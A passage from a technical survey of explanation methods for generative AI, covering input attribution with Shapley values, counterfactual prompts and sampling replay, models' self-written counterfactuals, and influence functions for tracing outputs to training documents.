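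People disagreed with that recommendation in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants compared coloured highlights on news articles and chose the ones they thought better explained how DistilBart had generated its summary. With C-LIME, 54.5 percent chose the BERTScore version and 35.2 percent the log-probability version. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60.2 and 34.1 percent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this to imply that in some cases nothing may be lost by having only the text. That seems too generous, because the participants could not rerun the model and so were judging plausibility, or how convincing the highlights looked. According to the paper's limitations section, the survey measured perception, and the deletion tests measured fidelity more directly. The participants also saw no significant difference in fidelity between C-LIME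 and PartitionSHAP, although the deletion test had scored them 14.7 and 10.7 on the same dataset and model.

The models in these tests are small and old. DistilBart has 306 million parameters, Flan-T5-Large has 770 million and Flan-UL2 has 20 billion, and none is a modern chat assistant. Later work on input attribution has used somewhat newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, but none of the studies discussed here tests a 2026 flagship model. Only the text-only scalarizers would work on GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders cannot see its token probabilities.

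It is also harder to measure how much a sentence in the report matters when the model reasons at length before it answers. If we delete the sentence but keep the original reasoning, the reasoning may already contain what the sentence said, so the sentence will seem unimportant. If we let the model reason again, each rerun takes much more compute, and the new reasoning may differ by chance.

### Retrieved passages that repeat or need each other

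Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, so the model's answer depends on text the user didn't type. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to motivate what it calls context traceback: finding the few passages, among perhaps 200, that led to an answer.

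Two simple approaches, removing one passage at a time (leave-one-out) and testing each passage alone, can miss passages that the model used. Suppose two passages each give the release date of a television series. Removing either changes little, because the other still supplies the date, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. Testing each passage alone fails when the model has to combine them. If one passage says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie, the model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie, but both passages get a low score because neither supports that conclusion without the other.

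Shapley values give credit in both cases, since they average over all combinations. It is worth working out what they give. Let the answer score 1 if the model has what it needs and 0 otherwise:

| Case | Each passage tested alone | Each passage removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both passages are needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values correctly identify the two passages, but they are the same in both rows, so they don't show whether a person needs to delete one passage or both. She must delete both if either false passage alone is enough to produce a false answer, but only one if the answer needs the two together. The two crude tests each fail alone, but used together they would have distinguished these cases.

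TracLLM reduces the computation by searching in groups. To find the five most important passages among 200, it would divide them into ten groups of 20, score each group, keep the five highest-scoring groups, split those in half, and repeat until each group holds a single passage. A passage such as "Alice is taller than Bob" contributes a great deal when the passage about Charlie is present and little otherwise, so a plain average dilutes its contribution. Wang and colleagues therefore average only the largest contributions, for example the top fifth. This suits an investigator looking for the passages responsible for an output, but the scores no longer add up to the total, so the method loses the completeness that made Shapley values attractive for the credit scorer.

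In one test, an attack called PoisonedRAG planted false passages in a question-answering dataset, and TracLLM found 89 percent of them. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model to cite its own sources, which takes much less computation, but instructions planted in the retrieved text could make it cite the wrong passages. Attribution by rerunning the model does not rely on the model's own citations.

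An answer often contains several facts, and a reader may want to check only one. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a single word of the answer, such as a year or a name, to individual tokens in the context. For every position in the context, the method stores an embedding of the preceding words together with the word that follows. It then finds the stored positions most similar to the point in the answer where the word appears, predicts the next word by a vote among them, and computes each position's Shapley value for that vote. The vote is simple enough that the values can be computed exactly without billions of reruns. The paper reports an 11 to 23 percent improvement in accuracy over earlier methods on two benchmarks.

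However, TokenShapley computes Shapley values for the vote, which stands in for the language model. If the context contains "2019" after very similar words, TokenShapley will find it, even if the model had learned the year in training and would have written it without the passage. This hardly matters to someone who wants to verify the year, since she now has a place to look, but someone investigating why the model wrote it would have to delete the passage and run the model again.

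### When the output is a random draw

With the log-probability scalarizer, sampling causes no trouble. The summary is fixed, and each altered report gives it one definite probability, apart from small rounding differences on the hardware. With a text-only scalarizer, the model has to write a new text each time, and the same altered report can get a different score on every run. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out what this does to the guarantees behind Shapley values. They consider three:

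- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the difference between the score with all the inputs and the score with none. For the credit scorer this was local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same contribution.
- Null player: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.

Efficiency fails if the model writes a new text each time a score is needed. Suppose a report has two sentences, and the model's summary scores 0.1 with neither, 0.4 with only sentence 2 and 1.0 with both. With only sentence 1, it scores 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next. Sentence 1's contribution is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to sentence 2. Using the first run, this is ½(0.7 − 0.1) + ½(1.0 − 0.4) = 0.6. Sentence 2's contribution is calculated the same way and, using the second run, is ½(0.4 − 0.1) + ½(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.4. The contributions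 add up to 1.0, but the two sentences together raise the score by only 0.9. The score for sentence 1 alone is added in one calculation and subtracted in the other, so it would have cancelled if both had used the same run.

Naudot and colleagues count symmetry and the null-player property as satisfied, provided the equal scores they require are observed. That condition will often fail when the model's output is sampled. Even if a sentence has no influence on the model, the generated text can differ slightly with and without it, which gives the sentence a small positive or negative contribution. The guarantee therefore holds formally, but users cannot rely on it to give irrelevant sentences a contribution of zero.

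One reply is to store the first output for each combination and reuse it, which restores all three properties. If the stored output in the example is 0.7, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.3. If it is 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to 0.9, as they should, but the division between the sentences still depends on a random draw that the user never sees. Naudot and colleagues similarly warn that stored outputs can make the model seem less random to users than it is.

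Another reply is to run each combination several times and take the average. Naudot and colleagues note that this steadies the contributions without restoring efficiency, because two averages of a few runs still differ. However, the expected score of each combination is a fixed number, so Shapley values computed from expected scores would have all three properties, and averaging over more runs brings the estimates closer to those values. The obstacle is the amount of computation. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so at 20 runs each, a single explanation would take more than 20,000 calls to the model.

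The paper also tests versions that need less computation. GPT-4.1 mini read lists of four to ten symptoms and named a likely disease, and each method's contributions were compared with the full Shapley calculation. The version with stored outputs matched the full calculation most consistently, while leave-one-out's agreement varied with the number of symptoms. A version that considers only three neighbouring symptoms at a time fell between the two and needs about 64 calls for ten symptoms. It loses both efficiency and symmetry, even when the model always gives the same output for the same input. MExGen's L-SHAP, which reduces computation in a similar way, also doesn't guarantee that its scores add up.

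### Deleted words and plausible replacements

All these methods need a way to remove part of the input. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, but deleting single words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and a model's response to broken text may reveal little about how it handles normal text. The credit scorer had a milder form of this problem when varying income and debt ratio separately produced combinations no applicant would have.

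Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over everything that could have stood in the word's place. The score of prompt token i for a response r is

Aᵢ = log [ Pr(r | whole prompt) / Pr(r | prompt with token i unknown) ]

A language model doesn't directly supply the lower probability, since it only predicts forwards. But one can put each word w of the vocabulary into the gap, ask how probable the response would then be, and weight the result by how well w fits the rest of the prompt:

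Pr(r | prompt with token i unknown) = Σ_w Pr(r | prompt with w in place i) × Pr(w | rest of the prompt)

The weights come from Bayes' rule, again using only the model's own next-token probabilities. Suppose the word is "bridge" and, given the rest of the prompt, the probabilities are 0.5 for "bridge", 0.3 for "road" and 0.2 for "school". If the response has a probability of 0.20 with "bridge", 0.05 with "road" and 0.01 with "school", the weighted average is 0.117, and the score is log(0.20/0.117), or about 0.54. Implausible words barely affect the average because their weights are close to zero.

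But if the rest of the prompt makes "bridge" almost certain, the average is almost the same as the original probability, so the score is close to zero however much the response depends on the bridge. A low score can mean either that the model didn't use the word or that the other words already implied it. The credit scorer had the same ambiguity when debts and missed payments were correlated. Scores can also be negative, when a different word would have made the response more probable. In one example, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer.

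Because a sampled text may not be typical, Shilpika and colleagues also ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response. That works for a short continuation, but the same 300-token summary might never occur twice. The method takes a lot of computation, because it tries the entire vocabulary in every position, and it requires token probabilities. They tested it on seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On the six models where they could compare it with five other attribution methods, they describe its results as better or close in most cases. This is encouraging for a method with no settings to adjust, but it is weak evidence for large models.

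*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replace the words that LIME chooses to hide, leaving every other word unchanged. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. With only 20 variants per text, LIME-LLM's word scores agreed much better than LIME's with the words that human annotators had marked as decisive. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a random ranking scores 0.5, LIME-LLM reached 0.681 against 0.510 for LIME on film reviews, 0.627 against 0.336 on hateful and offensive posts, and 0.598 against 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences.

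Agreement with annotators tests plausibility, although the paper presents it as a test of fidelity. Some of the agreement might also come from Claude, which can recognize the words that make a review negative, as the annotators can, and uses that ability when asked to reverse the label. A classifier that relied on some odd cue would provide a better test, because a faithful explanation would have to disagree with the annotators. Mihaila and colleagues explained only BERT classifiers and 150 short texts, and say they have not yet evaluated the method on generative models.

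The evidence from generated text is less favourable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used BERT to fill in masked words and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. BERT is much weaker than Claude at generating text, so this doesn't settle whether model-written replacements help. Captum lets the user name the replacements, for example Seattle for Palm Coast. The sentence stays natural, but the score then describes the effect of living in Palm Coast compared with Seattle, and another city might give a different score.

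### The case that ordinary attribution is enough

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post by the statistician Christoph Molnar on the blog Mindful Modeler, argues that feature attribution still fits despite all these adjustments. Like Zhao and colleagues, Molnar treats next-token prediction as classification, with the tokens of the vocabulary as the classes. Given the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", the model he used assigns "No" a probability of about 36 percent. One can pick "No" as the class, switch the eight tokens of the question on and off, and compute Shapley values as for any other classifier. For a longer answer, one repeats this for each token of the answer, keeping the earlier answer tokens in place.

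This is right about the calculation, and it is the strongest reason to think that attribution carries over. The definition of a Shapley value doesn't need to change. In Molnar's example, eight input tokens and six output tokens give 48 values, but a report of 1,000 tokens and a summary of 300 would give 300,000, which is too many for a reader to use. Someone has to group the input and combine the output, and the bridge example shows that different ways of combining can single out different sentences. Molnar recommends grouping input tokens and points out that the choice of replacements affects the interpretation.

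The post also notes that Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, and that GPT-5 and Claude return no token probabilities. Users can still record whether the most probable token changes, but the explanation then misses any influence too weak to change it. LIME had the same problem with the bank that revealed only its decisions.

Attribution therefore applies to a summary as it does to a credit score, but whoever computes it has one more choice to make and report. An attribution for a generated text is incomplete unless it specifies the scalarizer, the units and the replacements. For example, "Sentence 1 scored 0.65" means little alone, but it becomes checkable once we add that 0.65 is the drop in the mean log-probability of the whole summary when sentence 1 is deleted.

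### Generated images

With a generated image, the user wants to know which word of the prompt produced which region. Suppose the prompt is "a red kite above a grey lighthouse" and the image shows a lighthouse with a red door. A single score for "red" over the whole image would be of little interest, since the user can see that the image contains something red. She is more likely to ask why the door is red. For that she needs a map for each word, laid over the output, whereas the highlights for a summary are laid over the input.

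Deleting "red" is again the obvious test, but it can also change the image's layout. If one generates the image again without the word, using the same random starting noise, the lighthouse may move to the left. Every region then changes, and measuring the change in each region would attribute the lighthouse's position to "red". For text, the log-probability scalarizer avoids this problem by keeping the original output fixed, but common image generators don't directly provide a probability for each region.

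A widely used alternative is to examine the generator's attention weights, which requires no reruns. In many text-to-image models, attention layers weight the words of the prompt differently for each patch of the emerging image. Averaging these weights over layers and steps gives a heat map for each word. If the map for "red" covers both the kite and the door, this suggests that the colour spread from one object to the other.

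Such maps require access to the model's internals, and a map that outlines the kite is not necessarily faithful. Comparing it with a human outline tests whether the map locates the object, but the word may also have influenced regions outside the object. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain the output of language models. Shilpika and colleagues describe earlier findings that these weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. A more direct check would be to weaken the attention between "red" and the door, leave the rest of the process unchanged, and see whether the door loses its colour.

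## A changed prompt: counterfactual explanations of generated text

The refused borrower's counterfactual was a debt ratio of 0.225 instead of 0.5. In general, a counterfactual explanation for an input x is a changed input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where f is the model and d measures the distance between two inputs. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, reviewed 66 studies that apply this definition to text. In their account, the changed text has to land in a different class, as when replacing "fantastic" with "terrible" turns a positive sentence into a negative one. If f writes a paragraph, every part of the formula needs more work. The measure d has to compare two prompts, the sign ≠ has to compare two paragraphs, and f(x) has to stay the same as long as nobody changes x.

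### What the definition needs when the output is a text

Researchers usually measure the distance between two prompts by counting edits. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) counts how many times its program blanks out a piece of the prompt and fills the gap. Other researchers compare embeddings of the two prompts. These measures can disagree, because inserting "not" is a single edit that reverses a request, while a close paraphrase may change most of the words but little of the meaning.

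The rule for deciding whether two answers differ matters more. Suppose a model receives the prompt "Tell a nervous traveller whether the mountain road is open in January". The table shows one counterfactual under each of three rules.

| Rule | Change to the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | None | "Please don't worry, but the road is closed then." |
| Different wording | "Tell" becomes "Inform" | "There is no need to worry, but the road is shut then." |
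| Different claim | "January" becomes "July" | "Please don't worry, the road is open then." |
| Different tone | "nervous" becomes "seasoned" | "Road closed then." |

Each change replaces one word, so we can't choose between them by counting edits. Almost any edit would satisfy the wording rule, so "Inform" explains very little. The claim rule picks out the month, and the tone rule picks out the traveller's nerves. But under the claim rule, "closed then" and "open then" count as contradictory even though both can be true, because "then" refers to different months. Comparing only the two answers doesn't show whether the edit changed the model's answer to the same question or changed the question itself.

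Sampling causes the remaining difficulty. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, and a sentiment classifier scored most of the stories as negative but some as positive, so a single run could not show that "horrible" made the difference. They run each prompt many times, combine the scores, and look for words whose removal moves the combined score across a threshold. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero. Many stories were still negative, so a user who wanted hardly any negative stories would have needed a different explanation, if one existed.

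Their program masks one word at a time with underscores and keeps each word whose masking is enough on its own. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first. The result is minimal in the sense that no part of the change would be enough alone, but it may not be the smallest possible change.

The number of runs matters. In one test, two small models each wrote ten news stories from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", and a classifier labelled eight of each model's stories right-leaning. The threshold was five. With Llama 3.1 8B, masking "RFK" lowered the count to three. With OLMo 2 1B, masking "Trump" lowered it to zero, and masking "to" lowered it to one.

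Ten runs are too few to trust the result for "RFK". If the true rate were 60 percent no matter which word one masked, a count of 3 or lower would still occur about 5 percent of the time. With ten words to try, the chance of at least one such false explanation is about 43 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the counts of 0 and 1, but it is hard to see why "to" should make a story right-leaning. Perhaps the underscores, rather than the missing word, changed the output.

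Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three things, each of which needs its own method: an edited prompt, an edited output under the same random draw, and a contrast with a named alternative.

### Editing the prompt

CELL searches for the prompt closest to the original whose answer differs enough from the original answer, according to a scoring rule the user chooses. It splits the prompt into pieces of one to three words, blanks some of them out, has a smaller language model fill the gaps, and sends the new prompt to the model under study. After scoring the answers, it continues from the most promising prompts until one passes the threshold or the search reaches its limit on calls. It needs no token probabilities, so it would work on a commercial model that returns only text.

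One of the rules scores how likely the new answer is to contradict the old one, and another scores how much less helpful it is. Luss and colleagues tested both rules on 500 prompts about moral questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, CELL found a sufficiently less helpful answer for 89 to 95 percent of prompts but a contradictory one for only 58 to 71 percent, depending on the size of the pieces. The edits amounted to 16 to 32 percent of the prompt's length in words. In one case, the model had answered a question about right-wing conservatism by calling political trends complex. Dropping "right-wing" from the question led to an answer that the scorer counted as the opposite.

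CELL scores only one answer per changed prompt. In a separate comparison, the share of its answers that contradicted the original rose from about 75 percent at a temperature of 0.25 to about 84 percent at 1.75. Some of these contradictions may come from random sampling rather than the edit, because a search that tries many prompts and keeps the best-scoring answer will also keep some that scored well by chance.

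### Replaying the random draw

A user may instead want to know how an answer would have continued if the model had chosen a different word. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, it might thank the user for asking. Both the new colour and the new random numbers contribute to that difference. If the model reuses the original random numbers, it continues that purple is the colour of lavender.

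To replay a draw, one has to separate the model's probabilities from the randomness. Chatzi and colleagues use a sampler that picks

next token = the token t with the largest log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The system records the state of its random number generator at every position and can then recreate the same noise for a changed text. Reusing the original seed is not enough, because the model resumes partway through the text while the random numbers start from the beginning.

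The same technique works for a changed prompt. Suppose the probabilities of "closed" and "open" are 0.6 and 0.4 for January, and 0.1 and 0.9 for July. If the noise is 0.2 for "closed" and 0.3 for "open", the January totals are −0.31 and −0.62, so the model writes "closed". With the same noise, the July totals are −2.10 and 0.19, so it writes "open". Across all draws that give "closed" for January, the replay gives "closed" for July one time in six, compared with one time in ten for a fresh July run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that token-level counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the original token. Reusing the noise keeps irrelevant differences out of the comparison, but it also makes an edit look a little less influential than it is in fresh runs.

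The result also depends on the sampler. Suppose the system lists the tokens from most to least probable and draws one number between 0 and 1 to choose among them. The probabilities are the same as before, but now every draw that gives "closed" for January gives "open" for July. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two mechanisms can agree on every probability and still imply different counterfactuals. They chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. That is a reasonable convention, but it isn't based on a discovery about the language model.

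Their method can also infer suitable noise from a finished text when the original noise wasn't recorded. They used it to compare a model's texts before and after its internals were edited, and found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated passages. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the replay to prompts. It changes the target score in a request for student writing and keeps the noise, so that the new text resembles the old one apart from its quality. These uses all require token probabilities.

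### Naming the alternative

A credit scorer has only two answers, so "what would have changed the answer?" and "why refusal and not approval?" have the same reply. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) relies on this for text classifiers. It treats an explanation as an answer to "Why p and not q?", where p is the actual output and q is an alternative, and supplies the smallest edit to the input that produces q. A generated text has countless alternatives, so the person asking has to name one.

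The explanation for a generated word can change with the alternative it is compared to. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that continues "Amanda was respected by some" with "waitresses". The word "some" explains why the model chose "waitresses" over "waitress", while "respected" explains why it chose a word for people over "pictures".

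Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed in 2022 to compute such a contrast by measuring how the gap between the two tokens' scores responds to a tiny change in each word of the prompt. This requires neither finding a new prompt nor generating a new answer. The method is feature attribution with a particular scalarizer, such as log p(actual) − log p(alternative), and it extends to whole answers if someone writes out the alternative. However, the response to tiny changes may not predict what happens when a word is removed entirely. One can instead delete the word and recompute the gap, but this takes more model runs.

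### Models that write their own counterfactuals

Asking the model itself for a counterfactual is much less work, and the reply is easy to check by submitting the changed input in a new conversation and seeing whether the answer changes. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that the model's answer would become a given target, and then answered the rewritten version.

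The tasks were yes-or-no decisions about people (including loans), income prediction, the sentiment of financial tweets and film reviews, logical relations between two sentences, and school arithmetic. In the plain prompting variant, the model rewrote the input directly. In another, it first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only those. The researchers also tested whether keeping the earlier exchange in context affected the model's answer to the rewritten question. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B in percent. The last column is the size of the successful edits in the plain variant, relative to the length of the longer text.

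| Task | Reached the target, plain prompt | Same, earlier exchange in view | Reached the target, words listed first | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | 90 | 77 | 47 | 30 |
| Income above $50,000 | 67 | 99 | 69 | 9 |
| Financial tweets | 88 | 71 | 93 | 48 |
| Film reviews | 94 | 86 | 83 | 42 |
| Sentence pairs | 87 | 69 | 91 | 38 |
| Arithmetic | 13 | 61 | 10 | 5 |

Arithmetic was usually the hardest task, and with the plain prompt the other six models succeeded only 0 to 6 percent of the time. In one case, a Llama model had to change a problem about a parcel's weight so that the answer went from 16 to 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. When the earlier exchange stayed in the context, Mistral Small's success rate in arithmetic rose from 0 to 86 percent. The problems were no better, but the context now included the target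 answer. Any test of a self-written counterfactual therefore has to start a new conversation.

In the results Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report for the plain prompt, across three pairs of small and large models, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. This conflicts with their statement that smaller models tended to succeed more often than larger ones.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues studied the effect of model size directly in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model wrote its counterfactuals in a new conversation ("plain"), in the same conversation as its first answer ("same chat"), or after listing the decisive words ("words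 first"). It always judged the result afresh. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped for five of the ten models.

| Model | Reviews, plain | Reviews, same chat | Reviews, words first | Sentences, plain | Sentences, same chat | Sentences, words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 11 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 97 | 94 | 65 | 61 | 64 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 96 | 89 | 87 | 91 | 87 |
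| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 9 | 12 | 53 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 85 | 83 | 94 | 95 | 92 |

On average, each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points. The two largest models changed 8 to 22 percent of a film review and 21 to 25 percent of the text in the sentence task. Listing the words first mainly made the explanations more plausible, since in most settings the edits more closely matched the evidence that human annotators had marked. Kalyvas and colleagues say in one place that it also made flips rarer, but it had no consistent effect on them, beating the plain prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons.

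A high flip rate is weak evidence of self-knowledge on its own. A model that replaces every harsh word in a review with praise will almost certainly flip its verdict, but this shows only that it can recognize praise. Finding the smallest change that works is harder, and with free text nobody knows what that change is. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using three small artificial datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each had two to four features and contained every combination of their values, fewer than 2,000 in all. The researchers recorded the model's answer to every case, so they could look up the nearest case with a different answer.

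Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. When asked for a counterfactual, o3 always gave one that flipped its answer, but it overshot the smallest change that would have done so by 16, 42 and 50 percent of the full range in the three datasets. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data in 46 percent of cases. When asked for the smallest change instead, o3 flipped its answer only around 40 percent of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9 percent of the answers to this second prompt made the smallest change that would flip the model's answer, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset.

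When asked, o3 always identified the closest of four cases, so a lack of arithmetic does not explain the models' failures. They seem to lack the ability to predict their own answers. One DeepSeek model's reasoning often referred to the classifier as if it were another system, and explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability, whereas the September study found a strong effect of size. These results are compatible because the September study measured flips and how close the edits stayed to the text, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

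None of these experiments covers open-ended text. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left it out because it is hard to judge automatically, and Kalyvas and colleagues tested only two-way classification. The models tested are also at least a generation older than those of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Advice for the user and for the person decided about

The borrower could act on her counterfactual by repaying part of her debt, which researchers call recourse. A prompt writer can act on a counterfactual more easily, because rewriting a prompt takes little effort and she can test the new version at once. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words most overrepresented in their explanations of right-leaning stories and picked 100 new headlines in which these words were common. OLMo's stories leaned right for 49.8 percent of these headlines, compared with 38.3 percent for random ones. Replacing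 the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", lowered the figure to 31.4 percent.

Knowing what in a prompt caused an unwanted output does not always show the user how to fix it. Removing "horrible" produces happier dog stories, but that doesn't help a user who wants a horrible story. Finding the smallest change also matters less for prompts than for credit decisions. A borrower wants the smallest change because every thousand she repays is a sacrifice, whereas a user can rewrite her whole prompt if that works better.

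A person about whom a model decides is in a different position from the person who writes the prompt. Suppose a bank clerk gives a language model an applicant's file, with instructions, and asks whether to lend. The nearest changed prompt may alter the bank's instructions or the clerk's description of the applicant's job, and the applicant controls neither. A useful search would need to keep these fixed and vary only the facts she can change, adjusting linked facts such as income and debt ratio together. Since the output is a yes or a no, as with a classifier, the original definition then applies, except that the model must be run repeatedly.

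The bank should run that search itself rather than ask the model for the answer. Mayne and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model classifies as at high risk of heart disease. The model's explanation might be that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If 125 would have been enough, he would be trying to lower his blood pressure further than he needs to. If the model's answer is 130 when asked for the smallest change, he may reach 130 and still be classified as high risk. An applicant who repays a loan on such advice could waste her money by repaying more than she needs to, or too little to change the decision.

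A counterfactual may still be useful to a loan applicant when it gives her nothing to repay or improve. If changing "casual work" to "freelance work" in the clerk's notes makes the model approve her loan, she has a good reason to challenge the refusal.

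## A fact traced to training documents: explanation by example

The bank could show the refused borrower the records of past applicants with figures like hers, which only requires a way to measure how alike two applicants are. Someone who reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" in a chatbot's answer may want to see the documents the model learned this from. Similarity is not enough to identify them, because a document that closely resembles the sentence may have had no influence on the model's writing it.

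Training data attribution estimates how a model's output would differ if its developers had removed or reweighted particular training examples. Unlike attribution to text in the prompt, it concerns documents that are not in the model's input and affect its output only through the small changes they made to its parameters during training.

### Retraining without the document

The ideal answer comes from training the model again without the document and comparing the two models. Let θ̂ be the parameters after training on all n documents, and θ̂₋z the parameters after training on all of them except document z. The effect of z on a query q is then

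L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂)

where the loss L(q, θ) is the negative log-probability that the model gives to "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in". This is a scalarizer, as with the summary. If the probability of "Warsaw" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 without the document, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, and the document's effect is about 0.41. Researchers call this the leave-one-out effect.

Even two models trained on the same data differ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in a random order. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, therefore define influence as an expected difference over this randomness. Estimating it takes many training runs per document, and a large language model learns from far too many documents for even one run each.

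### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. They come from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017, as *Under the Influence* (2026) recounts. Instead of removing document z, one changes its weight in training by a small amount ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

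At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The gradient ∇L is a list with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Every document has a weight of 1/n to begin with, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the query loss gives the estimate:

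L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the training loss, ∇L(z, θ̂), describes how the loss on document z changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how tightly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger where the constraint is weaker. The gradient of the query loss then converts this parameter change into a change in the model's answer. A positive result means that the document made "Warsaw" more probable.

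The approximation is good when one record is a small part of the data. Suppose the bank estimates a repayment rate θ from four past borrowers, one of whom repaid, using the loss ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 otherwise. The best θ is 0.25, H is 1, and the gradient for the borrower who repaid is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. According to the formula, removing her record lowers the estimated rate by 0.75/4, or about 0.19. The rate actually falls by 0.25, to zero, because none of the other three repaid. With 100 borrowers, 25 of whom repaid, the formula gives a fall of 0.0075 when one who repaid is removed, and the true fall is 0.0076.

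### What a large model forces

For a model with four billion parameters, H has 16 quintillion entries, so nobody can store or invert it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways around this. Many methods ignore how the network's layers interact. One of them, EK-FAC, also approximates the curvature within each layer. Others compress the gradients by random projection, and the simplest, Grad-Dot, drops H and multiplies the two gradients together.

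The derivation also assumed that training had reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. *Under the Influence* points out that a neural network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train until it stops falling. H may then have no usable inverse, so practitioners usually add a small constant to it, called damping. Because of these problems, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets the score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do.

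*LoRIF* (2026) compares the scores of an influence method called LoGra with the measured effects of removing training sequences from a small GPT-2 model's data. The researchers chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random for removal. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one sequence missing, 2,550 runs in all. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged about 0.36. The scores contained some information about which sequences mattered, but not enough to rank two particular documents reliably.

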